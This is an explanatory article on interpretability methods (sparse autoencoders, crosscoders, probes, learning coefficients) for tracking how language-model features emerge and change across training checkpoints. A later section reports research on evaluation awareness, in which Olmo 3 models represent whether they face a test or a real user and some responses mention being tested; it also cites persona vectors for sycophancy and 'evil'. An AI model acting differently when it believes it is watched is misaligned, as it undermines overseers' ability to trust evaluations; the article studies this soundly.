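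The statistical methods can be used to study labelled behaviours across checkpoints. Such a study would need latents that correspond between checkpoints. Where the labels describe the model's own responses, it would preferably also use different texts at each checkpoint. A fair comparison would test joint selection against separate lassos and a single lasso on the pooled data, with every method allowed the same number of variables and refitted without a penalty. A more demanding test would select variables using all but one of the behaviours, then train a probe for the remaining behaviour on only those variables and a few dozen labels. If that probe did no better than one using the same number of variables chosen from those few labels alone, joint selection would have found little that the behaviours share.

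## How can the same feature be recognised at different points in training?

When SAEs are trained separately on two checkpoints, their latents come in different orders. A researcher can run the same texts through both checkpoints and pair the latents whose activations correlate most. But the SAEs can also divide the same activations differently, so some latents may have no exact match.

Suppose the first dictionary has one latent for dates, active on 10% of tokens. The second has a latent for months and a latent for years, each active on half of those tokens. If every latent is either 0 or 1, the date latent has a correlation of only 0.69 with each of the other two. One-to-one matching would pair the date latent with one of them at a mediocre score, and the other would look like a new feature, even if the network represented dates the same way both times.

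One way round this is to compare whole dictionaries instead of individual latents. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained a separate SAE with 32,768 latents at each of six checkpoints of a bilingual Japanese and English model, from training step 10 to step 988,240. They labelled each latent English or Japanese if the texts that activated it most were at least 90% in that language, and mixed otherwise. Most latents were mixed early in training, but the share fell in the middle and then rose again. The early mixed latents responded to random fragments, while many of the late ones responded to the same meaning in both languages, so the label alone can't distinguish noise from shared meaning. The researchers also examined 100 latents per checkpoint by hand and found that latents for single tokens became common before latents for broader concepts.

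These shares describe the dictionary as a whole, so we can't tell from them whether a particular English latent later became bilingual. They also depend on the dictionary's size, because a large dictionary can split one concept over several latents and a small one can merge several concepts into one latent. To follow individual latents, researchers can keep one dictionary fixed across checkpoints, update a dictionary from each checkpoint to the next, or train a single dictionary on several checkpoints at once.

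### Keeping one dictionary frozen

To use a frozen dictionary, researchers train an SAE on one version of the model and apply it unchanged to later versions. Each latent keeps the same encoder weights, so any change in its activations on a fixed text comes from the model.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used this method on copies of Gemma 3 1B, each fine-tuned on a single task. The table uses cosine similarity to compare activations and latents before and after training on 2,000 examples. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

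| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a substantial change in meaning. Simple geometry may explain part of the gap. Suppose each activation is the sum of a constant vector of length 10 and a perpendicular vector of length 2 that depends on the text. Replacing the second vector with another of the same length, perpendicular to both, changes everything specific to the text, yet the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is still 100/104, or about 0.96. The SAE subtracts a constant vector before encoding, so such a change can affect its latents much more strongly. Small changes can also have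 a large effect on the latents, because a latent that falls just below its threshold drops to zero. Chopra didn't measure how much random changes of the same size would lower the similarity of the latents, so 0.557 is not the share of features that survived.

To find which latents changed, Chopra pushed the original activations along the main directions of change and listed the latents that most often switched on or off. Another language model then sorted these latents by their descriptions. At layer 22, code-related latents made up four of the 10 latents listed for logical inference (40%) and five of the 20 listed for mathematics (25%), though neither task involves programming. This suggests that fine-tuning also disturbs unrelated features, but the lists are short.

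Chopra also claims that training a model to refuse harmful requests affects early layers more than late ones, because the lists for that task had 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But each list contains ten latents for every direction of change that the analysis flagged as unusual, so the counts reflect three unusual directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, not how many latents changed. In the table above, refusal training changed the latents at layer 7 slightly less than the other two tasks did.

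A frozen dictionary can become less accurate as the model changes. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five rounds on text that the previous round's model had written. They trained a control copy of each model on the same amount of real text. Compared with the controls, the frozen SAEs reconstructed the self-trained models' activations less and less accurately. In Gemma, reconstruction stayed largely stable at layer 5 but deteriorated sharply at layer 19. This is a harsher test than most model updates, because by the fifth round the self-trained Pythia's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) on real text was 2.13 times that of its control.

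Reconstruction error can rise because the dictionary no longer fits the activations, or because the activations have become harder to represent with any dictionary. Suppose two-dimensional activations have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the dictionary contains a single direction, which lies along the first axis. The reconstruction error is then 1. If training rotates the activations by 30 degrees, the error with the frozen direction rises to 1 + 3 sin² 30° = 1.75, while a direction fitted to the new activations would still give an error of 1. The increase of 0.75 is therefore due to the outdated dictionary.

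A frozen dictionary also has no latent for a concept that the model learns later. The activity for that concept either goes into the reconstruction error or spreads over old latents, which makes their descriptions misleading.

### Updating the dictionary at each checkpoint

Gupte and colleagues also continued training the original SAE on each new version of the model. This removed most of the extra reconstruction error, even in Gemma's layer 19, so the main problem had been that the SAE was out of date. But individual latents didn't always recover. In Pythia, probes that used only the best one, two or five latents still did worse than on the control model. Probes that used all the latents did about as well as on the control, so the information was still there but spread across more latents. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind. Gupte and colleagues trained each sequence of models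 only once, so they can't tell how much the results vary between runs.

A dictionary can rebuild activations perfectly and still have less useful latents. Suppose property A sets the first latent and property B sets the second. Rotating the two dictionary directions by 45 degrees changes the latents to

(A + B)/√2 and (B − A)/√2

The reconstruction is identical, and a probe with access to both latents can still recover A by subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2. But a probe restricted to the first latent responds equally to A and B. Gupte and colleagues make this argument for a linear autoencoder without a sparsity penalty. A real SAE's penalty discourages such mixtures, so the argument shows only that latents can become less useful in this way.

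*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAE-Track, a method that updates the dictionary through a whole training run. The SAE for each checkpoint starts from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE, then trains on the new activations. After the first checkpoint, this takes less than a twentieth of the usual number of training steps. It also gives each latent number a continuous history. The method relies on activations changing slowly, and Xu and colleagues prove that a single training step changes an activation by less than any chosen amount ε if the learning rate is small enough. But activations at two checkpoints n steps apart can differ by up to nε, so the guarantee is weaker for widely spaced checkpoints.

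One study followed 256 randomly chosen latents through the training of Pythia-410M by comparing the tokens that activated each one most. Some latents responded to the same token throughout. Others changed from one token to another, or from a single token to a broader concept, and some began as noise and came to respond to a coherent group of tokens. Latents for single tokens existed even before training, when the network had learned nothing. An SAE can distinguish tokens in a random network because the residual stream starts with each token's embedding.

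To measure how gradually concepts form, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens, in context, that most activated each latent at the final checkpoint. At every earlier checkpoint, they computed the average cosine similarity between the activations for those tokens and subtracted the average for random tokens. For concepts, this difference mostly rose smoothly. Because the tokens come from the final checkpoint, the measure can't show features the network acquired and later lost. The latents' directions kept changing after their meanings had settled, and stabilised only late in training.

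When a tracked latent switches from responding to one token to responding to another, the model may have reused the direction for something else, or the SAE's training may have reassigned the latent. Starting each SAE from the previous one's weights makes reassignment less likely but doesn't rule it out. Xu and colleagues report that their SAEs behave much like conventionally trained ones, which is better evidence for the overall pattern than for the history of any individual latent.

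### Learning one dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids matching by learning one set of latents for all the checkpoints. For each token, it takes the activation hₜ from every checkpoint t and computes a single list of latents:

z = ReLU(Σₜ Eₜ hₜ + b)

A separate decoder for each checkpoint rebuilds that checkpoint's activation from the list:

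ĥₜ = Dₜ z + cₜ

Each checkpoint thus has its own encoder matrix Eₜ, decoder matrix Dₜ and constants cₜ, but they all share z. If dₜ,ᵢ is column i of Dₜ, the loss is

loss = Σₜ ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ zᵢ ‖dₜ,ᵢ‖

Unlike in most ordinary SAEs, the decoder columns can vary in length, and their lengths measure how much each latent contributes at each checkpoint. The penalty includes these lengths, so shrinking a latent's activation and lengthening its columns to compensate does not lower the penalty.

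For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm of latent i is

r = ‖d₂,ᵢ‖ / (‖d₁,ᵢ‖ + ‖d₂,ᵢ‖)

A value near 0 suggests that the later checkpoint has lost the feature, a value near 1 that the feature is new, and a value near 0.5 that both checkpoints have it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a similar score, which also runs from 0 to 1:

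s = ½ (1 + (‖d₂,ᵢ‖ − ‖d₁,ᵢ‖) / max(‖d₁,ᵢ‖, ‖d₂,ᵢ‖))

They class a latent as specific to the earlier model if s is at most 0.1, shared if s is between 0.4 and 0.6, and specific to the later model if s is at least 0.9.

| Earlier length | Later length | r | s | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Shared |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | New |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | Lost |
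| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 | None of the three |

The angle between a latent's two decoder columns shows how far the feature's direction has turned, which their lengths don't show. In the toy network from the first section, training moved refusal from (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) to (2/3, −2/3, 1/3). A crosscoder could represent refusal with one latent whose decoder columns are these two vectors. Its relative norm would be 0.5, because both vectors have length 1, and the angle between them would be 64 degrees. A frozen dictionary can't distinguish a feature that has turned from one that has weakened.

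### Following grammar through pretraining

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study how models learn subject-verb agreement. They chose checkpoints of Pythia-1B where its accuracy or its activations changed sharply, which were after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, accuracy on a set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90%. The crosscoders had 16,384 latents and were applied to activations from the middle layer at two or three checkpoints at a time.

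Decoder norms cover every latent, including the many that have nothing to do with grammar. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measured each latent's effect on the task. For a text such as "The granddaughters of every customer", the next token should be "don" (from "don't") and not "doesn". They computed

m = log p(wrong token) − log p(correct token)

and defined the latent's indirect effect as m with the latent set to zero, minus m without this change. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.3 and the wrong one 0.1, and removing a latent makes both 0.2. Then m rises from −1.10 to 0, so the indirect effect is 1.10. Since testing thousands of latents one by one would take too long, Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients.

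The relative indirect effect is the absolute effect at one checkpoint divided by the sum of the absolute effects at all checkpoints. The table shows this share for several latents in Pythia-1B.

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", alone or in words such as "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
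| Multi-word nouns, mainly in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Latents for particular word pieces became less important, while latents for grammatical classes became more important. Among the 100 latents with the largest effects, many mattered at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, two checkpoints with about the same accuracy. But others mattered at only one of the two, so the way the model handled agreement kept changing after its accuracy had levelled off. A smaller group mattered at 1 and 286 billion tokens but not in between. They were generally harder to interpret and often responded to punctuation or seemingly random tokens.

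OLMo-1B showed a similar shift towards grammatical classes. In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, several early latents for a single language were replaced by latents that worked across languages. One of these responded to the words for "boss" in English, French, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish. By 341 billion tokens, languages written in the Latin script shared more of their ten most important latents than before. Hindi shared fewer, and most of those it shared responded to punctuation or brackets.

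The relative indirect effect uses absolute values, so a latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks shared. It also depends on how well the crosscoder reconstructs the activations. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced the activations with the three-checkpoint crosscoder's reconstructions, the model's next-token loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The crosscoder therefore missed more of what mattered at the final checkpoint.

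The gradient estimates were checked by removing the ten most important latents for each task one at a time and measuring the actual change. In Pythia, the ratio of a latent's measured effects at two checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the relative indirect effect and 0.787 with the relative decoder norm. This shows that the estimates are accurate, but it is not independent evidence that the latents are real features, because the check measures the same quantity that the estimates approximate.

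### Why a shared feature can look new

The crosscoder's penalty can make a feature look specific to one model when both models have it. Minder and colleagues identify two ways this can happen.

The first is complete shrinkage, which follows from the soft-thresholding rule for the lasso. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in a chat model and 0.2 in the base model it came from, and its latent has an activation of 1 whenever the feature is present. If we ignore all other latents, the rule makes each decoder length equal to the feature's strength in that model minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the decoder length is 0.8 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The relative norm is then 1, so the feature looks entirely new, although the base model already had it at a fifth of the strength.

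The second problem, latent decoupling, can occur even when the feature is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can represent the feature with one latent that has a decoder length of 1 in each model, which gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. It can also use two latents that are active on the same tokens, one with lengths (1, 0) and one with (0, 1). The penalty is again 2, so using the shared latent does not lower the loss. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical decoder directions in the two models.

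To detect these errors, they take a latent that looks specific to the chat model and ask how much of its contribution is present in each model's activations. For the base model, they find the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β z d(chat) − h(base)‖²

over many tokens, where z is the latent's activation and d(chat) is its decoder column for the chat model. They do the same with the chat model's activations and divide the first β by the second. In the shrinkage example, the multipliers are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 1/0.8 = 1.25. Their ratio is 0.2, the feature's true relative strength. Applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error distinguishes the two problems, because a shrunken feature ends up in the error and a decoupled one in the reconstruction.

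The proposed correction, called BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the largest latent activations across a batch of inputs. Removing the penalty on decoder lengths reduces the pressure to shrink a weak feature to zero. The limit on how many activations are kept also discourages splitting a shared feature into two latents, because both would count towards it.

Minder and colleagues compared the methods on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder with the penalty produced 3,176 latents that looked specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced fewer, and most passed. They included latents for false claims by the user, for questions about the model's own feelings, and for several kinds of request the model refuses.

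To test whether these latents affect behaviour, they added sets of them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions still were from those of the unmodified chat model. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest norm scores into two halves by score. Early in a response, adding the higher-scoring half reduced the gap by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by only 6%. With the penalty-trained crosscoder, higher-scoring latents did no better than lower-scoring ones, so the score was not a useful guide to what fine-tuning had changed. Even with the BatchTopK crosscoder, the reconstruction error over full responses contained at least as much of the difference between the models as all of the latents did.

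Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders with the penalty, and the relative indirect effect doesn't avoid the problem. Removing a latent changes the activation at a checkpoint by zᵢ times the latent's decoder column for that checkpoint, so if the penalty has shrunk that column to zero, the latent's effect is also zero. Some latents that seemed to matter at only one checkpoint may therefore represent features that other checkpoints also had.

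### Attaching later versions to an existing dictionary

A crosscoder has to train on all its checkpoints together, so each new version of the model normally requires a new crosscoder, with a new set of latents to describe. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) propose a dictionary that stays fixed as models are added. They trained it on four language models from different developers, each with its own encoder and decoder. During training, all the models jointly determine the active latents half the time, and one randomly chosen model determines them the other half. Each model's latents must also reconstruct the other models' activations.

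On average, the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the activation variance as separate SAEs did. On the same text, the correlation between a latent's activations in different models was 1.8 times as high as for latents from separate SAEs matched after training. Part of this agreement arises because the training objective rewards it.

Ognev and colleagues attach another model by training only a new encoder and decoder, leaving the latents and their descriptions unchanged. They attached both fine-tuned and unrelated models, so a developer could in principle use the method to keep the same latents through a series of updates. But the new encoder learns to reproduce the latents that the original models select, which makes it in effect a large set of probes with the old latents as labels. A successful match shows that the new version's activations contain the same information, but it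 doesn't show that the model uses that information in the same way. The method also has no latent for a concept that exists only in the new version.

### What a match establishes

When a crosscoder matches a latent between two checkpoints, it finds a pattern that helps rebuild the activations of both. The match doesn't show that the feature is active on the same tokens in both, because the crosscoder computes only one activation value, z, for all the checkpoints. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations.

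Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, developed a way to read each checkpoint separately. They studied a small reasoning model, the student, before and after training in which it wrote answers and a teacher model scored every token. Their crosscoder took activations from the student before training, the student after training and the teacher. To read one version of the student, they fed its activation into both of the student's encoders and kept the teacher's input fixed. The result then depends on the sum of the two encoder weights and not on the difference between them. Leaving out the other version would be unreliable when the two are nearly identical, because training determines the sum of the weights but barely constrains each one. If both versions have almost the same activation, weights of 1 and 1 give nearly the same result as weights of 3 and −1.

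With this method, they found no latents that the student had gained or lost in any of three experiments. For more than 98% of frequently used latents, the frequency of activation changed by less than 20%. Some changes were quite specific. In one experiment, a latent for the word "Wait", which often marks a second thought in reasoning text, was active 35% less often in the student after training. It was active 34% less often in the teacher than in the original student.

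The absence of new latents is weaker evidence than it appears from these numbers. The student's activations before and after training differed by only 7% to 12% of their length, which is about 0.5% to 1.4% of their squared length. The crosscoder is trained to minimise squared error, and using a latent for a small new feature reduces that error only slightly. In one of the three experiments, training also barely changed the student's behaviour.

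Yu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that changes in shared latents can affect accuracy. They also trained a student on the teacher's written answers before the same kind of distillation. This extra step raised average accuracy on three mathematics competitions from 17.6% to 22.0%. When they imposed the resulting changes in latent activity on the student trained without the extra step, leaving its weights unchanged, its accuracy came close to that of the better student. Applying the same changes to shuffled latents had no such effect.

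A matched feature may also have become useless to the rest of the network. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe how a network can forget a feature when the vector that represents it shrinks or turns. They measure how cleanly the network represents feature i with its allocated capacity:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

Here φᵢ is the feature's vector, and the sum covers all the features in the layer, including i itself. If two vectors of length 1 have a dot product of 0.6, each has a capacity of 1/1.36, or 0.74. If the first shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.41 and interference from the second makes it harder to read, a loss that later layers can't undo.

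If a feature's vector only turns, without overlapping more with other features' vectors, the feature is still easy to read in principle, but later layers may still read the old direction. In the toy network, a layer that reads the old refusal direction gets 1.33 instead of 3, while a crosscoder would correctly show that both checkpoints represent refusal. The behaviour could weaken while the feature stays intact, and further training could restore the behaviour by realigning the later layers. To tell whether the network still uses a matched feature, researchers have to remove the feature at each checkpoint, along that checkpoint's own decoder direction, and compare the effects on behaviour.

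## When in training do signals appear and settle?

A signal's history contains at least three events. The signal becomes readable when a probe fitted at a given checkpoint can separate examples by label. Its direction settles when the directions fitted at successive checkpoints stop changing. Behaviour begins to follow the signal when the signal's reading predicts what the model does, or when changing the signal changes the output. These events can happen far apart in training, and researchers need a different test for each.

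### Progress measures for grokking

A small network that learned modular addition provided an early demonstration that an internal measurement can change before test performance does. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so on a clock with 113 numbers, 100 + 50 gives 37. A network trained on part of the addition table may memorise that part, do badly on the remaining sums for a long time, and then improve abruptly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

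Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer transformer had learned by the end of training. As the paper's companion website explains, the network turns each number into a rotation, combines the two rotations, and scores every possible answer c with terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113

The whole number k is the frequency. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. But with a single frequency, some wrong answer always scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, so the network adds terms with several different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar method in two-layer networks as a majority vote among frequencies.

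Once they knew which few frequencies mattered, Nanda, Chan and colleagues could compute two progress measures at every earlier checkpoint:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies remain. It falls as the general method takes shape.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples without the key frequencies. It rises as the network depends less on memorised answers.

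Nanda, Chan and colleagues found that both measures changed steadily before test performance jumped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to memorised answers, which add noise that interferes with the general method even after the network has learned it. Grokking happens while training removes this noise. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* likewise finds that weight decay removes the frequencies the network doesn't need.

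The sudden jump therefore followed gradual changes inside the network, but the researchers could see those changes only in hindsight, because they identified the key frequencies from the finished network. The measures also require an exact account of the algorithm, which nobody has for a behaviour such as sycophancy.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient requires no knowledge of the algorithm. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions. Lau and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed it as a measure of a network's complexity. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the trained weights w* whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. For small ε, and leaving out a possible logarithmic factor,

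V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The coefficient is the exponent λ. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is x² + y². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, which is proportional to ε¹, so λ is 1. If the loss is x² alone, y can take any value, and the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, which is proportional to ε^½, so λ is ½. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the disc's area 100 times smaller but the strip's width only 10 times smaller. When the loss curves upward in all d directions, λ is d/2, and every redundancy in the weights lowers λ.

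A low coefficient indicates a simple solution. According to *Patterning* (2026), the coefficient determines which of several algorithms with equal loss Bayesian learning will favour. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this idea to grokking, where the memorised and the general solution both fit the training data. However, the theory describes ideal Bayesian learning, which ordinary training may not follow.

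Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a space of millions of weights. Researchers instead sample small random changes around w* and compute

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of training examples and β controls how closely the samples stay to w*. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) interprets the estimate as the typical rise in loss when the parameters change in ways that remain plausible given the data. The estimate is sensitive to β. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* warns that with a high β the samples move too little and the estimate is noisy, while with a low β they can move to a different solution.

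The coefficient is computed without labels, so it can show that something changed but not what. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) recalls that Hoogland and colleagues used it to divide the training of a small language model into five stages. In the early stages the model learned common word pairs and longer patterns, and later it formed attention heads that copy repeated sequences. They didn't determine the main change in the fifth stage. A labelled probe, by contrast, can detect only the property in its labels. It would be sensible to use the coefficient to choose the checkpoints at which to fit such probes.

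### When does a signal become readable?

Wu and Wei fitted a new truth probe at each of several OLMo-3 checkpoints, using the last token and a million labels. The table gives the error (1 minus AUROC).

| Checkpoint | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early (10,000 steps for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of first pretraining stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of second pretraining stage | 0.105 | not measured |
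| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| Final fine-tuned model | 0.096 | 0.062 |

In these figures, the point in training at which truth became readable depends on the error cutoff and the number of labels. The 7B model's error fell below 0.2 during the first stage but was still slightly above 0.15 when that stage ended. With 1,000 labels, the error was 0.21 for the 7B base model and between 0.14 and 0.16 for its fine-tuned versions. With a million labels, the errors of each model's three fine-tuned checkpoints were within 0.002 of one another, so supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had already produced the whole gain from fine-tuning.

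Part of the fall in error may also come from the model learning more facts, with no change in how clearly it represents truth. The truth dataset consists of specific facts, and no probe can detect whether a statement is true from a model that hasn't learned the relevant fact.

The wording of the examples also matters. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fitted four kinds of probe at 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, spaced 1,000 steps apart. One dataset contrasts sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Another uses milder words whose moral meaning depends on context, as in giving the last loaf of bread to a hungry or a wealthy stranger. The last column of the table below gives the accuracy of a classifier whose only input is which words a sentence contains.

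| Property | First step with 70% accuracy | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral meaning in context | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Correct grammar | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

The more the words alone give away, the earlier the property seems to appear. The order may therefore reflect the datasets as much as the model's development. (The date for moral meaning in context also varied from 4,000 to 7,000 steps with the split between training and test data.)

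Reblitz-Richardson got better evidence by training the probe on three types of sentence and testing it on a fourth, which shared almost none of the words that determined the label. Accuracy on the fourth type rose from 55% before the model was trained to 78% at step 5,000, and stayed near 82% from about step 9,000. A words-only classifier reached about 60% on the same test. The model had evidently learned something about moral meaning that carried over to new words.

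Extracting persona vectors requires the model to write the examples itself. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried to extract vectors for four traits at 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, and first succeeded after about 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model couldn't write coherent text that showed the traits, so the representations may have formed before the method could detect them. The vector for "evil" reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour still had barely any effect at the end of pretraining.

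### When does the direction settle?

The earliest persona vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the vectors for the same traits at the end of pretraining. Two random directions in such a high-dimensional space would almost always have a cosine similarity close to 0, so the early vectors were already partly aligned with the final ones. The similarity then rose steadily, with the largest changes early in training.

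Some of this turning may come from the examples used to compute the vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the model's "evil" responses showed more sadism as training went on. Each checkpoint's vector is computed from its own responses, so it depends on both what the checkpoint writes and how it represents the trait. Running one fixed set of texts through all the checkpoints would separate these two effects.

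Despite the large angle, the early vectors could steer the finished Instruct model, though vectors from later checkpoints generally had a stronger effect. The early vectors may still work because a vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the final one has 30% of its length along that direction, so a strong enough push along the old vector also pushes along the new one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning inherits the directions from pretraining instead of building new ones. The steering test supports this, but it doesn't measure how far the Instruct model's own directions have turned.

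Fine-tuning changed how strongly the vectors worked. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) weakened only the impoliteness vector. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) weakened the "evil" and sycophancy vectors, and reinforcement learning weakened them only slightly further. Most of these results also held for another open model, Apertus-8B, whose first available checkpoint comes after 1.4% of pretraining. The exception was the "evil" vector, which had almost no effect on the fine-tuned model when it was taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens.

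A direction can also settle abruptly. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied whether models represent the difference between a test and ordinary use. They used 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The difference between the average activations gave a direction for each version of Olmo 3. The cosine similarities were:

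| Comparison | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and fine-tuned versions | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Between any two fine-tuned versions | at least 0.998 | at least 0.998 |

Between the base version and SFT, the direction turned by about 44 degrees in the 7B model and 34 degrees in the 32B model. Neither DPO nor reasoning training then turned it by more than about 4 degrees. The probe could already separate test prompts from real conversations in the base models, and it did so better after SFT. The 16 pairs differ in only a few words, so the direction may have stayed stable partly because the models kept representing those words in the same way.

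### What can a flat probe score hide?

A refitted probe can keep the same accuracy while its direction changes, as the persona vectors show. Even along a fixed direction, the two groups of examples can move further apart without raising accuracy much if nearly every example is already on the correct side of the boundary.

Reblitz-Richardson's fragility metric tests how far apart the groups are by adding random noise to the activations. The critical noise is the smallest tested amount that lowers the probe's accuracy below 60%. In a simple case, the readings for the two groups follow normal distributions with averages of −m and m and a standard deviation of s. Noise with a standard deviation of σ widens the spread to √(s² + σ²), so the accuracy is

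Φ(m / √(s² + σ²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Three cases show what the metric detects:

| Case | m | s | Accuracy without noise | Critical noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 97.7% | 7.8 |
| Groups twice as far apart | 4 | 1 | over 99.9% | 15.8 |
| All activations half as large | 1 | 0.5 | 97.7% | 3.9 |

In the second case, the critical noise doubles while accuracy rises by about 2 points. The last case shows a weakness of the metric. Relative to their spread, the groups are as well separated as they were at the start, but the critical noise has halved because the same noise is now larger compared with the activations.

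This weakness explained most of the change in OLMo-2 1B. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the moral probe's accuracy stayed near 95% while the average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7, which suggested that the representation had become much more fragile. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations at each layer and checkpoint to the same typical size, the critical noise barely changed, rising from 13.8 to 15.0. Rescaling also shrank the apparent difference between layers. At step 36,000, late layers tolerated seven times as much noise as early ones before rescaling, but only about twice as much after.

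One comparison held up after the correction. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of an early checkpoint on moral stories, repetitive moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and ordinary text. Probe accuracy was nearly identical across the three, at 74% to 75%. After rescaling, the critical noise was 1.37 for the copy trained on moral statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. (These values come from a formula instead of a fixed list of noise levels, so they aren't comparable with those above.) The difference between stories and statements was only just statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.91. This is real but modest evidence that a network's signals can change while probe accuracy stays flat.

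### When does behaviour follow the signal?

In Olmo 3, the share of responses that showed awareness of a test kept changing after the direction for evaluation awareness had settled. Heidari and colleagues used another language model to judge the responses. In the 32B model, the share rose from 0.9% in the base model to 3.4% after SFT, 3.8% after DPO and 6.1% after reasoning training. In the 7B model, it went from 0.5% to 3.7%, 2.5% and 3.2% at the same stages. Nearly all the positive cases after SFT were weak or ambiguous.

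The probe's readings did not predict which ordinary prompts would produce such responses. In every layer of the six models, the rank correlation between reading and judgement stayed below 0.19, about as low as for random directions. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction still made the models mention tests more often. This effect grew with each stage of fine-tuning, although the direction barely changed after SFT.

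*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* compares a signal with the model's behaviour on a memory test. The prompt assigns a task to each of several names, adds distracting text, and asks for the task of one name. With six name-task pairs, a random choice among the prompt's tasks would be right 17% of the time. During the pretraining of Pythia-1.4B, a refitted probe's accuracy rose from 26% to 97%, while the model's accuracy reached only 61%. At the last checkpoint, the probe found the correct task in 95% of the cases the model got wrong.

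The timing doesn't support interpreting this as grokking, with the signal appearing first and the behaviour later. The estimated training steps at which probe accuracy and model accuracy began to rise differed by a factor of only 1.15, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 1.6. Probe accuracy was also already above 17% at the first checkpoint, so the start of its rise wasn't observed. The probe and the model differed in how high their accuracy rose.

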